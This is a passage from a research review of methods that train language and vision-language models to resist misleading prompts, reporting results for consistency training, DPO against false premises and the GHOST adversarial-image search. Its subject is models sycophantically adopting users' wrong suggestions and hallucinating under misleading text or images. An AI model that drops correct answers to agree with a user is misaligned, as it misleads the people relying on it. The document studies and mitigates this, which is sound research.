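$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{misleading prompt}) - P(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{clean prompt})$$

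If a model picks option B on 10% of clean prompts and on 55% of prompts in which the user suggests B, its BRR is 45 points. A rate of zero means the suggestion makes no difference overall.

Gautam and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with two new methods. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches activations inside the feed-forward part of each layer, and attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The team trained each of five open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families on 4,000 prompts. The table gives averages over the five models, in per cent or percentage points.

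| Test | Before training | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRR, user suggestions on MMLU | 35.0 | 32.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| BRR, held-out cues | 28.9 | 23.6 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Agreement with the user on opinion questions | 90.3 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| Accuracy on clean MMLU questions | 68.2 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 |

The three methods that match internal states almost eliminated the effect of the user's suggestion. They did nearly as well on the cues that the models had not seen in training, which include distracting facts and arguments. This is the best evidence in text-only models that training against one kind of misleading prompt also helps against others.

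Accuracy on clean prompts changed by at most 1.6 points in any model. As in the previous experiment, the results don't include accuracy on the misleading prompts. Accuracy on those prompts probably rose, since it should be close to the clean level if the suggestion no longer affects the model's choices. But the model would then only be recovering answers it already gave on clean prompts.

The opinion questions come from a collection that Anthropic built with the help of language models. An agreement rate of 50% would mean no sycophancy. Wei and colleagues took their opinion questions from the same research and also found only modest improvement. BCT's average in this row depends heavily on Gemma 3 27B, whose agreement rate fell from 91.7% to 46.2%. The other four models' rates fell by about 2.5 points on average. Learning to ignore a suggested answer to a factual question seems to do little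 to stop a model from echoing the user's politics. This limitation matters less for hallucination because the opinion questions have no correct answer.

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT raised Gemma 3 4B's resistance to wrong suggestions from 62% to 74%, but Gautam and colleagues found no improvement on the same model, with a BRR of 52.0 points before training and 52.4 after. Across the five models, BCT cut the BRR on held-out cues by an average of 22%, less than the 37% Chua and colleagues had reported for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

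The training set-ups may explain much of this. Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method and updated the attention weights directly. Gautam and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, and they describe detailed tuning for their two new methods. Another of their results suggests that the BCT run was too weak. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT trained only on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful content out of a model) cut the BRR on held-out sycophancy cues to 42% of its original level, while BCT trained on sycophancy cut it only to 66%.

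That comparison needs some caution because the table with the 42% figure gives a ratio of 0.04 for MLPCT, while the main results imply 0.15. Even so, two studies report conflicting results for BCT on the same model, and the weaker result alone is not a good reason to prefer training on activations.

### Rewording without labels

A misleading opinion is easy to separate from the question, so BCT and ACT can use the prompt without it as a reference for training. When prompts differ only in wording, no version is obviously the clean one. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model toward its own majority answer across the different wordings.

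For each example, the model answers between 4 and 15 versions of the prompt. If more than half produce the same label, training makes that label more likely for every version. When the model is unsure about a version or gives a different label, a second loss moves its prediction towards its predictions for the majority versions it was most confident about. Training skips examples without a majority. Neither loss uses correct labels, although Hejabi and colleagues used labelled examples to choose which trained model to keep.

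Consistency here is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt get the same answer. If seven of ten versions produce "yes" and three produce "no", 24 of the 45 possible pairs match, so consistency is 53%. The measure of correctness is F1, a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed and false labels. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 11 datasets.

| Dataset | Agreement | F1 |
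|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 50.9% → 77.0% | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| ANLI, round 1 (whether one sentence follows from another) | 52.3% → 78.9% | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 (a harder version) | 52.8% → 68.7% | 31.0 → 35.8 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 66.9% → 78.5% | 47.5 → 56.5 |

On average, agreement and correctness both rose, but they did not always rise together. In the third round of ANLI, agreement increased by 16 points while F1 stayed near the level of random guessing among three labels. On WiC, agreement rose slightly while correctness fell slightly. The three datasets where the majority answer was least reliable, including WiC, had no meaningful gain in F1. HellaSwag alone accounts for over a third of the average improvement in F1.

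Most of the benefit came from the majority vote. Training on the majority label without the second loss raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, compared with 11.6 and 8.9 for the full method. An older method that pulls all versions towards one another, regardless of the majority label, slightly lowered agreement. Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results to Qwen, with gains of 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 in F1.

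Hejabi and colleagues also tested new prompts. On four datasets, they trained Qwen on some wordings and tested it on others, and F1 and agreement generally improved as the number of training wordings grew. They also trained on one dataset and tested on another. F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement in 64. The method therefore generalises beyond the wordings it trains on, but all of these were ordinary templates that weren't designed to mislead a model. The tasks also mainly test language understanding, so a higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean more accurate factual knowledge.

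### Factual questions in misleading words

Yu and colleagues come closer to testing factual accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on misleading paraphrases written by their model Hallucination-R1. For questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, they paired each paraphrase with the dataset's reference answer.

For the test, four paraphrasers each wrote eight versions of every question, and a judge removed those that changed the meaning. The table shows accuracy before and after training for two of the paraphrasers. PopQA is a second set of factual questions, which the researchers did not use for training.

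| Test questions and paraphraser | Individual paraphrases correct | All versions correct | At least one version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA, Hallucination-R1 | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% → 17.9% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

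Factual accuracy rose by 3–5 points on SimpleQuestions and 1–3 points on PopQA across the four paraphrasers. Consistency improved more. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, the model initially answered every version correctly for 14% of the questions it could answer at least once, and for 51% after training. The number of questions it could answer at least once fell, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became more consistent on facts it already knew.

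The gains also appeared with paraphrasers not used in training, so the model had not simply adapted to Hallucination-R1's style. The gains were smaller on PopQA than on SimpleQuestions, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the training dataset.

The experiment's main weakness is that it has no control model fine-tuned on the original questions. SimpleQuestions has short reference answers, such as the name of a language, so any fine-tuning on them could teach a model what kind of answer the dataset expects. A control would show how much of the improvement depends on the misleading paraphrases. Yu and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the original wording after training. They describe the experiment as preliminary. Its practical effect is limited, since the trained model still answered fewer than one in five SimpleQuestions items correctly in every version.

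### How much of the evidence is about dialogue?

Very little of this research covers conversations with several turns. Wei, Irpan, Hejabi, Yu and their colleagues all trained and tested on single prompts, as did Gautam and colleagues in their sycophancy experiments. The problem is different when a user repeats a wrong claim or objects after each answer, because the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt.

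Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B on conversations of up to 20 turns, but their aim was to reduce replies that resemble expressions of distress. The model comes to produce such replies when the user rejects every answer without giving a reason. BCT with calm replies as targets almost removed this behaviour. It did not make the model better at resisting misleading cues in single questions, where the average BRR went from 30.9 to 33.0 points. For cues that contained a misleading argument, the rate rose by 14.4 points. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to engage politely with whatever the user proposed. Training on long conversations is therefore not enough unless the target replies also maintain correct answers.

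*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) has a design closer to what is needed. Both training and testing use five-turn dialogues in which the user keeps pushing back and the model chooses from fixed answers at every turn. For questions with a false premise, the score compares each choice with the correct option. For debates, it compares each choice with the model's own first answer, so a model that never changes a wrong answer gets a perfect score. Only the first score can show a gain in factual accuracy. The training dialogues also use synthetic replies for the earlier turns, so the model doesn't practise on conversations that contain its own earlier mistakes.

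In some work on multi-turn dialogue, "consistency" means coherence across a conversation. *ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on about 15,000 generated conversations and had larger models rate the coherence of their dialogue. Qwen-2.5-7B's average rating rose from 6.36 to 7.32, compared with 7.10 after training on a similar number of real users' conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. These ratings don't measure whether a model rejects false claims, since a model can stay on topic while accepting one.

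*FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models in multi-turn conversations, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were still often sycophantic. A system prompt telling the model to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but made most of them colder towards the user. Such a prompt is very easy to try, but Irpan and colleagues did not include one as a baseline in their sycophancy comparison. It would be a useful baseline for any study of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is only worth the extra work if it does better than a sentence in the prompt.

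## How well does it work in vision-language models?

Adversarial prompt training makes VLMs much better at resisting the kind of misleading prompt they trained on. It can also reduce hallucinations on clean prompts, though how much depends on the measure. The models trained in the experiments below are all open and have about seven billion weights. Only Park and colleagues tested their models on prompts that followed earlier dialogue.

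### Questions asked after another question

Park and colleagues built a benchmark called EvalDial by placing a short dialogue before the questions in existing test sets. The benchmark supplies only the questions, so the VLM being tested answers the inserted question first, and its answer stays in the conversation when it answers the original test question.

The inserted questions are general, random or adversarial, as in the tests of loss masking. GPT-3 wrote ten general questions, such as "What is the dominant color in the image?" A random question might be about animals when the picture shows a car. The adversarial ones come from the Adversarial Question Generator.

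The visual questions come from OKVQA, GQA and IconQA, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The captioning tasks come from NoCaps, Flickr30k and WHOOPS, and are scored with CIDEr. These are early results, from 2024. The table shows how much of its score each model lost, on average, when earlier dialogue was added.

| Earlier dialogue | Questions, LLaVA-1.5 | Questions, after training | Captions, LLaVA-1.5 | Captions, after training |
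|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Random | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial | 13.1% | 5.4% | 21.0% | 1.4% |

These are relative losses. Adversarial dialogue lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the visual questions by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and the trained model's by 2.9.

General and random questions hardly lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, so training had little to improve there. The small average changes also combine gains and losses. After a general question, the trained model gained 2.8 points on OKVQA but lost 1.8 on GQA, where LLaVA-1.5 lost only 0.4. The accuracies behind the table's averages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each test had 500 questions. If so, the sampling error of a single score is about two points, and only the adversarial results show a clear difference.

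The content of the dialogue seems to matter more than its length. When Park and colleagues repeated the test question up to four times, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by at most one point.

Ordinary dialogue lowered accuracy far more in some other models. Random questions lowered the accuracy of MiniGPT-4, an older VLM, on visual questions by 35.1%, almost as much as the 37.7% drop from adversarial ones. Park and colleagues trained only LLaVA-1.5, so their experiment doesn't show whether training would help a model that ordinary dialogue affects this strongly.

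### How much of the gain is familiarity?

The training data and the benchmark overlap. Park and colleagues trained on 9,000 examples from OKVQA, 15,000 from GQA, 29,000 from IconQA, and 500 each from NoCaps and Flickr30k, alongside LLaVA's general instruction data. Most of this was already in LLaVA-1.5's own training set, and accuracy on the clean visual questions changed by only one or two points. Caption scores rose much more:

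| CIDEr | Clean prompt | After adversarial dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| NoCaps | 42.1 → 53.3 (+11.2) | 35.8 → 52.9 (+17.1) |
| Flickr30k | 31.0 → 39.5 (+8.5) | 19.9 → 38.7 (+18.8) |
| WHOOPS | 39.7 → 42.8 (+3.1) | 34.8 → 42.2 (+7.4) |

On NoCaps, about two thirds of the improvement under adversarial dialogue also appears on the clean prompt, which has no dialogue, so that share can't come from resisting one. CIDEr rewards a dataset's typical wording, and a few hundred captions may be enough to teach a model that style.

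WHOOPS gives the best evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. It is not on the list of training data, yet the loss from adversarial dialogue still fell from 12.3% to 1.4%. But the model might have learned to write captions in one short, standard style regardless of the preceding dialogue, and its CIDEr score would then hold steady for reasons unrelated to whether the caption is true. Testing this would require a control that is missing here, a LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on the same examples without the inserted dialogues.

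The choice of adversarial questions could also favour the trained model. Park and colleagues do not specify in the main text whether they repeated the generator's search after training. If they searched only against the original LLaVA-1.5, the questions targeted that model's weaknesses, and a new search might find questions that make the trained model hallucinate more.

### Two and four earlier exchanges

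On GQA, Park and colleagues also inserted two or four exchanges of dialogue before the test question. The table shows accuracy. Without any dialogue, LLaVA-1.5 scores 55.8% and the trained model scores 57.8%.

| Exchanges | LLaVA-1.5: general | Random | Adversarial | Trained: general | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 55.4% | 57.0% | 49.0% | 56.0% | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| Two | 52.4% | 54.0% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 55.4% | 55.0% |
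| Four | 53.4% | 53.2% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

The first adversarial exchange causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Adding three more lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by only another half a point, and the trained model remains about 6.5 points more accurate.

As general questions accumulated from one exchange to four, the trained model lost 3.4 points and LLaVA-1.5 lost 2.0. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the trained model's performance also stays stable on general questions. Training clearly prevented a decline only for random questions.

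This is still milder than a long conversation with a persistent user. The generator wrote each adversarial question separately to worsen the same final answer, so the questions don't build on one another as a user's objections would.

### Captions without any misleading text

*PerturboLLaVA* (ICLR 2025) tests whether training with misleading text also improves ordinary image descriptions. In one training example, the image shows a dog sitting on a motorcycle, and the question is who is sitting there. The text before the question says that motorcycles suit human riders, who need hands for steering and feet for control. In the paper's illustration, the model answers "a man" before training and "a dog" afterwards.

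The main tests ask the trained model to describe an image in detail. One measure, HalFscore, comes from the same paper. GPT-4o breaks each description into small facts, such as that a clock is on the wall or a mirror is pink, and compares them with facts from a detailed description written by a person. The comparison covers 1,000 images and gives three scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matching facts}}{\text{facts in the model's caption}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matching facts}}{\text{facts in the human description}}$$

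$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The other measure, CHAIR, is older and considers only objects. Two of the scores in the earlier comparison of training texts were CHAIR scores. CHAIRₛ, or sentence-level CHAIR, is the share of captions that mention an object not in the image, and CHAIRᵢ is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. Suppose a caption for the image of the green banana mentions a banana, a plate, a table and a knife, but there is no knife. One of the four objects is missing from the image, so CHAIRᵢ is 25%, and the caption counts as a failure in CHAIRₛ. If the caption also calls the banana yellow, neither CHAIR score changes, but precision falls.

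*PerturboLLaVA* compares its training with three other methods applied to LLaVA-1.5. VCD and OPERA change how the model generates answers. VCD subtracts predictions that come from the language prior, and OPERA corrects unusual attention patterns. RLAIF-V trains the model on preferences between answers, with a much larger VLM providing the feedback.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ |
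|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 53.3 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 54.2 | 15.0 |
| VCD | 58.8 | 46.7 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| OPERA | 58.6 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 14.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 57.7 | 47.2 | 51.9 | 18.1 | 4.7 |
| Training on misleading text | 59.5 | 46.5 | 52.2 | 36.1 | 10.4 |
| The same, with OPERA | 60.2 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 33.1 | 10.1 |

Training on misleading text raised precision by 6.2 points and recall by 0.7. The paper's text gives an F-score gain of 2.4, but its table shows 3.0, and recalculating the score from precision and recall supports the table.

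The improvement covers several kinds of error. False objects fell from 28.1% to 25.3% of all the facts in the captions, false attributes from 8.1% to 6.4%, and false relations from 10.5% to 8.8%. False attributes, such as wrong colours, fell the most in relative terms, by about a fifth.

The two measures rank the methods differently. VCD is almost as good as training on misleading text when measured by precision, but it barely improves on LLaVA-1.5 when measured by CHAIRₛ, where RLAIF-V is far ahead of everything else. Precision seems to compress the differences between models. Qwen2-VL is newer and much more capable than LLaVA-1.5, but its score of 60.8 is only 1.3 points above that of the trained LLaVA-1.5. One reason may be that the formula penalises a true detail if the human description leaves it out. CHAIRₛ exaggerates differences, because a longer caption has more chances to include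 a false object. The trained model's captions were about a tenth shorter, but CHAIRᵢ also fell by almost a third, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### Does the misleading text have to be relevant?

If relevance were essential, the version of *PerturboLLaVA* trained on random text should have improved very little.

That is what happened with CHAIRₛ, which fell only from 54.2 to 52.4 with random text, a tenth of the improvement from relevant text. But precision complicates the conclusion, because it rose from 53.3 to 57.1 with random text, about 60% of the improvement from relevant text. The F-score rose by 1.5 points, half as much as with relevant text.

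Relevance therefore seems to matter most for invented objects. A passage about a scene tends to make a model mention objects that usually appear in such scenes, so training on prompts with these passages gives it practice at not adding them. Random text may teach something more general, such as ignoring whatever precedes the question. This explanation is speculative, since the comparison has one trained model per condition and doesn't break down the random-text result into objects, attributes and relations.

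The caption tests also contain no misleading text, which is the case where relevance should matter most. They therefore can't show whether a model trained on irrelevant passages would resist a relevant one. EvalDial does test resistance to misleading dialogue, but Park and colleagues mixed general, random and adversarial questions in training and didn't test each type separately.

### Questions that assume something false

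A more recent experiment used false premises in both training and testing. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) first built a benchmark called HalluScope to separate poor vision from reliance on text. It has two sets of 3,000 photographs, with four questions about each photograph. Three are about whether an object is there: one that is present, a random one that is absent, and an absent one that would fit the scene. The fourth is about a detail of the absent object that would fit the scene, and is worded as if that object were there.

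The method finds the fitting object from how often things appear together. For two objects *a* and *b*, it calculates their pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

*P*(*a*, *b*) is the share of images that contain both objects, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the shares that contain each. Suppose baseball bats appear in 2% of images, baseball caps in 5%, and both in 1%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.1% of images. The actual share is ten times that, so their PMI is ln 10, about 2.3. For each candidate object, the method adds up its positive PMI scores with the objects in the picture, then picks the highest-scoring candidate that passes a check for absence. For one photograph of a baseball game, this was a baseball cap. The direct question is whether the image contains a baseball cap, and the fourth question is what logo is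 on the batter's cap.

Results on HalluScope follow the same pattern as those on PVFH-Bench, the earlier test with newspapers and magazines. LLaVA-1.5 recognised 95% of present objects and correctly denied 89% of absent objects chosen at random, but only 59% of absent objects that fitted the scene. It rejected only 6% of the false premises, while Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, rejected about 65%. Qwen2-VL's results on absent objects that fitted the scene may be slightly too high, because that model also helped to verify which objects were absent.

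### Training to reject false premises

Khayatan and colleagues then developed HalluVL-DPO, which trains on pairs of grounded and hallucinated answers. To generate a pair for a question with a false premise, the method works roughly as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini rewrites a caption as instructions for an image generator and lists fitting objects that should be absent.
2. Stable Diffusion 3 generates the image, and an object detector checks what is in it.
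3. GPT-5-mini writes a question that assumes an absent object is there, such as what colour the knife beside the banana is.
4. The VLM answers the question with and without a hint. A true hint, such as that there is no knife, leads it towards a grounded answer, while a false hint leads it towards a hallucinated one.
5. If the two answers differ enough, the grounded one becomes the preferred answer and the other the rejected one.

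A model trained only on questions with false premises could learn to deny everything, so the training set also includes questions with true premises, direct questions about objects, and full descriptions.

Length was a particular problem for descriptions. When Qwen2-VL wrote the pairs with a hint on only one side, the preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. A model trained only on these pairs wrote captions that were more than 70% shorter. Khayatan and colleagues therefore also made pairs with opposite hints on both sides, and pairs in which they replaced one sentence of a description with a false one and had the model continue from there. Both methods kept the two lengths almost equal.

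The weighted version of HalluVL-DPO multiplies the ordinary DPO loss for each pair of answers by a weight, *w*. GPT-5-mini scores how much the two answers differ, from 1 to 3. Two answers that say the same thing in different words score 1, while an answer that denies the knife is there and one that describes it score 3. *w* is this score divided by the average score for that kind of question. If the average were 2.5, a pair scoring 3 would have a weight of 1.2 and a pair scoring 1 would have a weight of 0.4, so the first pair would count three times as much.

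Training each model on 20,000 pairs took up to six hours on one A100 GPU. The table gives accuracy on HalluScope for the weighted version.

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Fitting absent object | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| After HalluVL-DPO | 84.3% | 95.2% | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
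| After HalluVL-DPO | 92.0% | 96.4% | 84.8% | 82.8% |

The gains on false premises are very large. They carry over from generated images to photographs, so familiarity with the test pictures can't explain them. But training and testing use the same kind of question, and GPT-5-mini wrote the false premises for both.

The first three columns show much less progress. LLaVA-1.5 became better at denying absent objects but worse at recognising present ones. If present and absent objects count equally, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 86.3%, and Qwen2-VL's fell from 92.1% to 91.3%. The training mostly taught LLaVA-1.5 to answer "no" more often, and only slightly improved its ability to tell present objects from absent ones. It changed how Qwen2-VL responds to a false premise but barely affected how well it recognises objects. This fits the view that such a model often perceives the image correctly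 and needs to learn when to contradict the question.

The scoring also makes it easy to pass the false-premise test. GPT-5-mini sees the answer and the name of the object, and counts an answer that doesn't mention the object as a rejection. A bare "silver" in reply to the question about the knife could therefore pass. CP-Bench, a separate benchmark, avoids this by showing the judge the question as well. It has 750 questions with false premises and 750 with true ones:

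| CP-Bench | False premises rejected | True premises accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.5% | 100% | 50.3% |
| After HalluVL-DPO | 73.5% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.2% | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| After HalluVL-DPO | 75.0% | 69.6% | 72.3% |

The improvement is real on this test too, since a model that denied every premise would average 50%. But training made LLaVA-1.5 considerably worse on true premises. It had accepted all of them before training, and afterward it wrongly denied that the object was there or declined to answer in more than a quarter of these cases.

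Giving more weight to clear contrasts contributes to this shift. In a separate test, Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on either 9,000 pairs with a score of 2 or 9,000 with a score of 3. With the second set, the model rejected more false premises (81%, up from 64%) but recognized fewer of the objects that were present (75%, down from 88%). They point out that more of the preferred answers in the second set were denials. The final method reduces this effect by calculating the weights separately for each kind of question.

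Training on one form of question doesn't automatically help with another. Antidote is an earlier preference method that HalluVL-DPO builds on. After Khayatan and colleagues retrained and retuned it on LLaVA-1.5, the model rejected 82% of false premises. But when asked directly about absent objects that would fit the scene, it correctly denied only 54% of them, fewer than before training. For example, it had learned to contradict "What logo is on the cap?" when there was no cap, but would still often answer "yes" to "Is there a cap?" When they removed one kind of pair from their own training data, performance likewise fell mainly on tests with a similar kind of question. The exception was pairs that gave a present object the wrong attribute, such as the wrong colour; removing those made results worse on all the tests.

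The weighted method also improved captions, lowering CHAIRₛ from 53.0 to 14.8 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 37.8 to 19.4 for Qwen2-VL. Both scores are much better than the 36.1 in *PerturboLLaVA*, but the training data here included descriptions chosen to contain fewer false objects, while *PerturboLLaVA* changed only question-answering examples. A third of the description pairs still came from the one-sided hints that favour short captions, so some of the reduction may come from captions that mention less.

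### Misleading images instead of misleading text

An image can also mislead a model even when the question is neutral. *HII-DPO* (2026) removes prominent objects from images and finds that VLMs of various sizes still describe the missing objects, apparently because the rest of the scene suggests them. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) searches for an image that causes a particular hallucination.

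In one example, the original image shows a banana on a plate and no knife. The method subtly reshapes the banana's stem to resemble the edge of a knife. Several VLMs that had correctly said there was no knife then say there is one, although a person can see that there isn't.

GHOST searches over an embedding of the image, *c*, by minimising:

$$L(c) = -\log p(\text{yes} \mid q, \Pi(c)) + \lambda_1 \cos(c, t) + \lambda_2 \lVert c - c_0 \rVert^2$$

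The first term makes the VLM more likely to say that the object is there. The function Π converts the embedding into the image vectors that this VLM uses. The second term discourages similarity to *t*, the embedding of a text description of the object, to keep the search from producing an image of a knife. The third term keeps *c* close to the original image's embedding, *c*₀. An image generator then turns the optimized embedding into a picture, which is discarded if an object detector finds the object in it. The search resembles the inner step of adversarial training, but it changes the image and keeps the question neutral.

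The method takes about ten seconds per image and succeeded on 29.9% of 9,423 images when tested on Qwen2.5-VL. Two thirds of those images also misled GPT-4o, so the weakness isn't specific to one model.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on the images, in what they call a "small toy setup". They added generated images that do contain the object, so that the model wouldn't learn to answer "no" to every generated image.

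| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, accuracy | 88.7 | 93.2 |
| CHAIRₛ (lower is better) | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| CHAIRᵢ (lower is better) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| VQAv2, ordinary visual questions | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| COCO caption quality | 72.8 | 71.5 |

The main gain is on POPE, whose questions closely resemble the training questions. The CHAIR scores come from a different captioning test than the one used for LLaVA-1.5, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The table also lacks a model fine-tuned on generated images without misleading details, which would show how much the search adds beyond ordinary training on these questions.

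Some of the training labels may be wrong. People reviewing the images for Qwen2.5-VL judged the object absent in 86.3% of their responses. In the rest, they may have seen the object that the model is trained to say is absent.

No test in this experiment puts a false premise or a misleading sentence in the prompt. A model could learn not to mistake a banana's stem for a knife and still, when a user asks about the knife's handle, describe the handle of a knife that isn't in the image.

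## Do gains from text-only dialogue carry over to dialogue about images?

No published study appears to have trained a model on text-only prompts that elicit hallucinations and then measured how often similar prompts mislead it in dialogue about images. The teams that trained on text also tested on text, while Park and colleagues' method and *PerturboLLaVA* both use images in training. According to *Talked Out of the Truth*, from August 2026, research on sustained pressure over several turns had used only text. Ma and colleagues' study is an exception, but it only tested existing models in seven-turn conversations about images and did not train any.

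Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist user pressure in text, and all three models also accept images. A first version of the test would only require asking the trained and untrained copies of each model the same questions about images.

### What a direct test would measure

The fairest test starts from one VLM and makes two trained copies. One copy trains on misleading prompts about images. The other trains on the same prompts with a written description in place of each image, such as "The photograph shows a green banana on a plate." The original model and both copies then answer a new set of questions, once with images and once with descriptions. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

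| Model | Flip rate, descriptions | Flip rate, images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% |
| Trained on text | 2% | 8% |
| Trained on images | 4% | 5% |

On images, text training lowers the flip rate by 12 points and image training lowers it by 15. If *F*₀ is the original model's flip rate on images, the share of the gain that transfers is:

$$T = \frac{F_0 - F_{\text{text}}}{F_0 - F_{\text{image}}} = \frac{20 - 8}{20 - 5} = 80\%$$

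The column for descriptions shows whether the text training worked. If the rate there had stayed at 10%, we could not have learned anything about transfer from a poor result on images.

The test also needs a control, because fine-tuning on descriptions and answers might lower the flip rate even without misleading sentences. If a third copy trained that way had a flip rate of 17% on images, the misleading prompts would account for only 9 of the 12 points. The number of questions also matters, because if each flip rate came from its own set of 500 questions, sampling error alone would leave the true share anywhere between about 60% and 100%. Researchers would also need to report the sycophancy rate and the correction rate separately.

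Models can answer some questions about an image without seeing it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed 104 of the 839 conversations generated for *MULTIVERSE*, a benchmark of four-turn conversations about images, because a model could answer without the image. If a transfer test included such questions, text training could raise the model's score without changing how it uses images.

Lee and colleagues also compared how models did when the earlier turns contained correct replies written in advance and when they contained the model's own replies. Most models did much worse with their own replies, and the largest drop was 44.64%, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. With the prepared replies, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 9 in the first turn to 32 in the fourth, apparently because the model learned from the good examples. A transfer test with prepared replies could therefore miss errors that build up over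 a conversation.

The misleading claim can also come in more than one form. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that take audio, tests written and spoken questions with both written and spoken cues. A similar study for images would put the false claim either in the user's message or in the picture, for example on a label. This would show whether training on text helps only when the claim is in the message.

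### The gap between images and text

VLMs give in to users more easily when the evidence is an image than when it is text. Pi and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about the presence, number, position and colour of objects in images, and wrote a description of each image that contained the answer. The user agreed or disagreed with either the right or the wrong answer, in the question itself or after the model's reply.

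| Model | Flip rate, image | Flip rate, description |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.44% | 13.54% |
| LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 15.56% | 5.00% |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 13.06% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4o | 12.36% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.68% | 2.08% |

Pi and colleagues call this the sycophantic modality gap. They suggest it arises because a VLM's backbone first trains on a huge amount of text and then on far fewer images, which leaves the model less confident about images.

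Pi and colleagues tested this explanation by lowering the resolution of the images, using a wider set of questions. At one sixteenth of the original resolution, the flip rate rose from 19.5% to 22.2% for InternVL2-8B, from 11.1% to 12.5% for InternVL2-Llama3-76B and from 18.6% to 22.3% for LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B. These increases fit the explanation, but at 1 to 4 points they are small compared with the gaps of 6 to 13 points between images and descriptions for the same models. The blurring may have been too mild, since scores on the clean prompt fell by less than 4%. They also did not measure the models' confidence directly.

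They also measured how much attention went to the image or the description before and after adding the user's opinion. In the fifth layer, attention to the image fell to 67% of its earlier level and attention to the description fell to 77%. In the tenth layer, the figures were 59% and 66%. Some decline is inevitable because the opinion's tokens take a share of the attention. Attention to the image falls more, but the difference between image and text is smaller in the tenth layer, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that the effect is stronger there. Like the earlier attention measurements, these show only an association.

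### Could uncertain perception explain the gap?

The questions are harder with images than with descriptions. A model that reads "a boy wearing a blue shirt" only has to find the word "blue", while a model that sees the photograph has to recognise the colour. On the clean prompt, InternVL2-Llama3-76B scored 795 out of 800 with descriptions and 683 with images. The gap may therefore reflect how sure the models were of their answers rather than a difference in how they treat the user.

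*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) separates a model's lead from a suggestion's push. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

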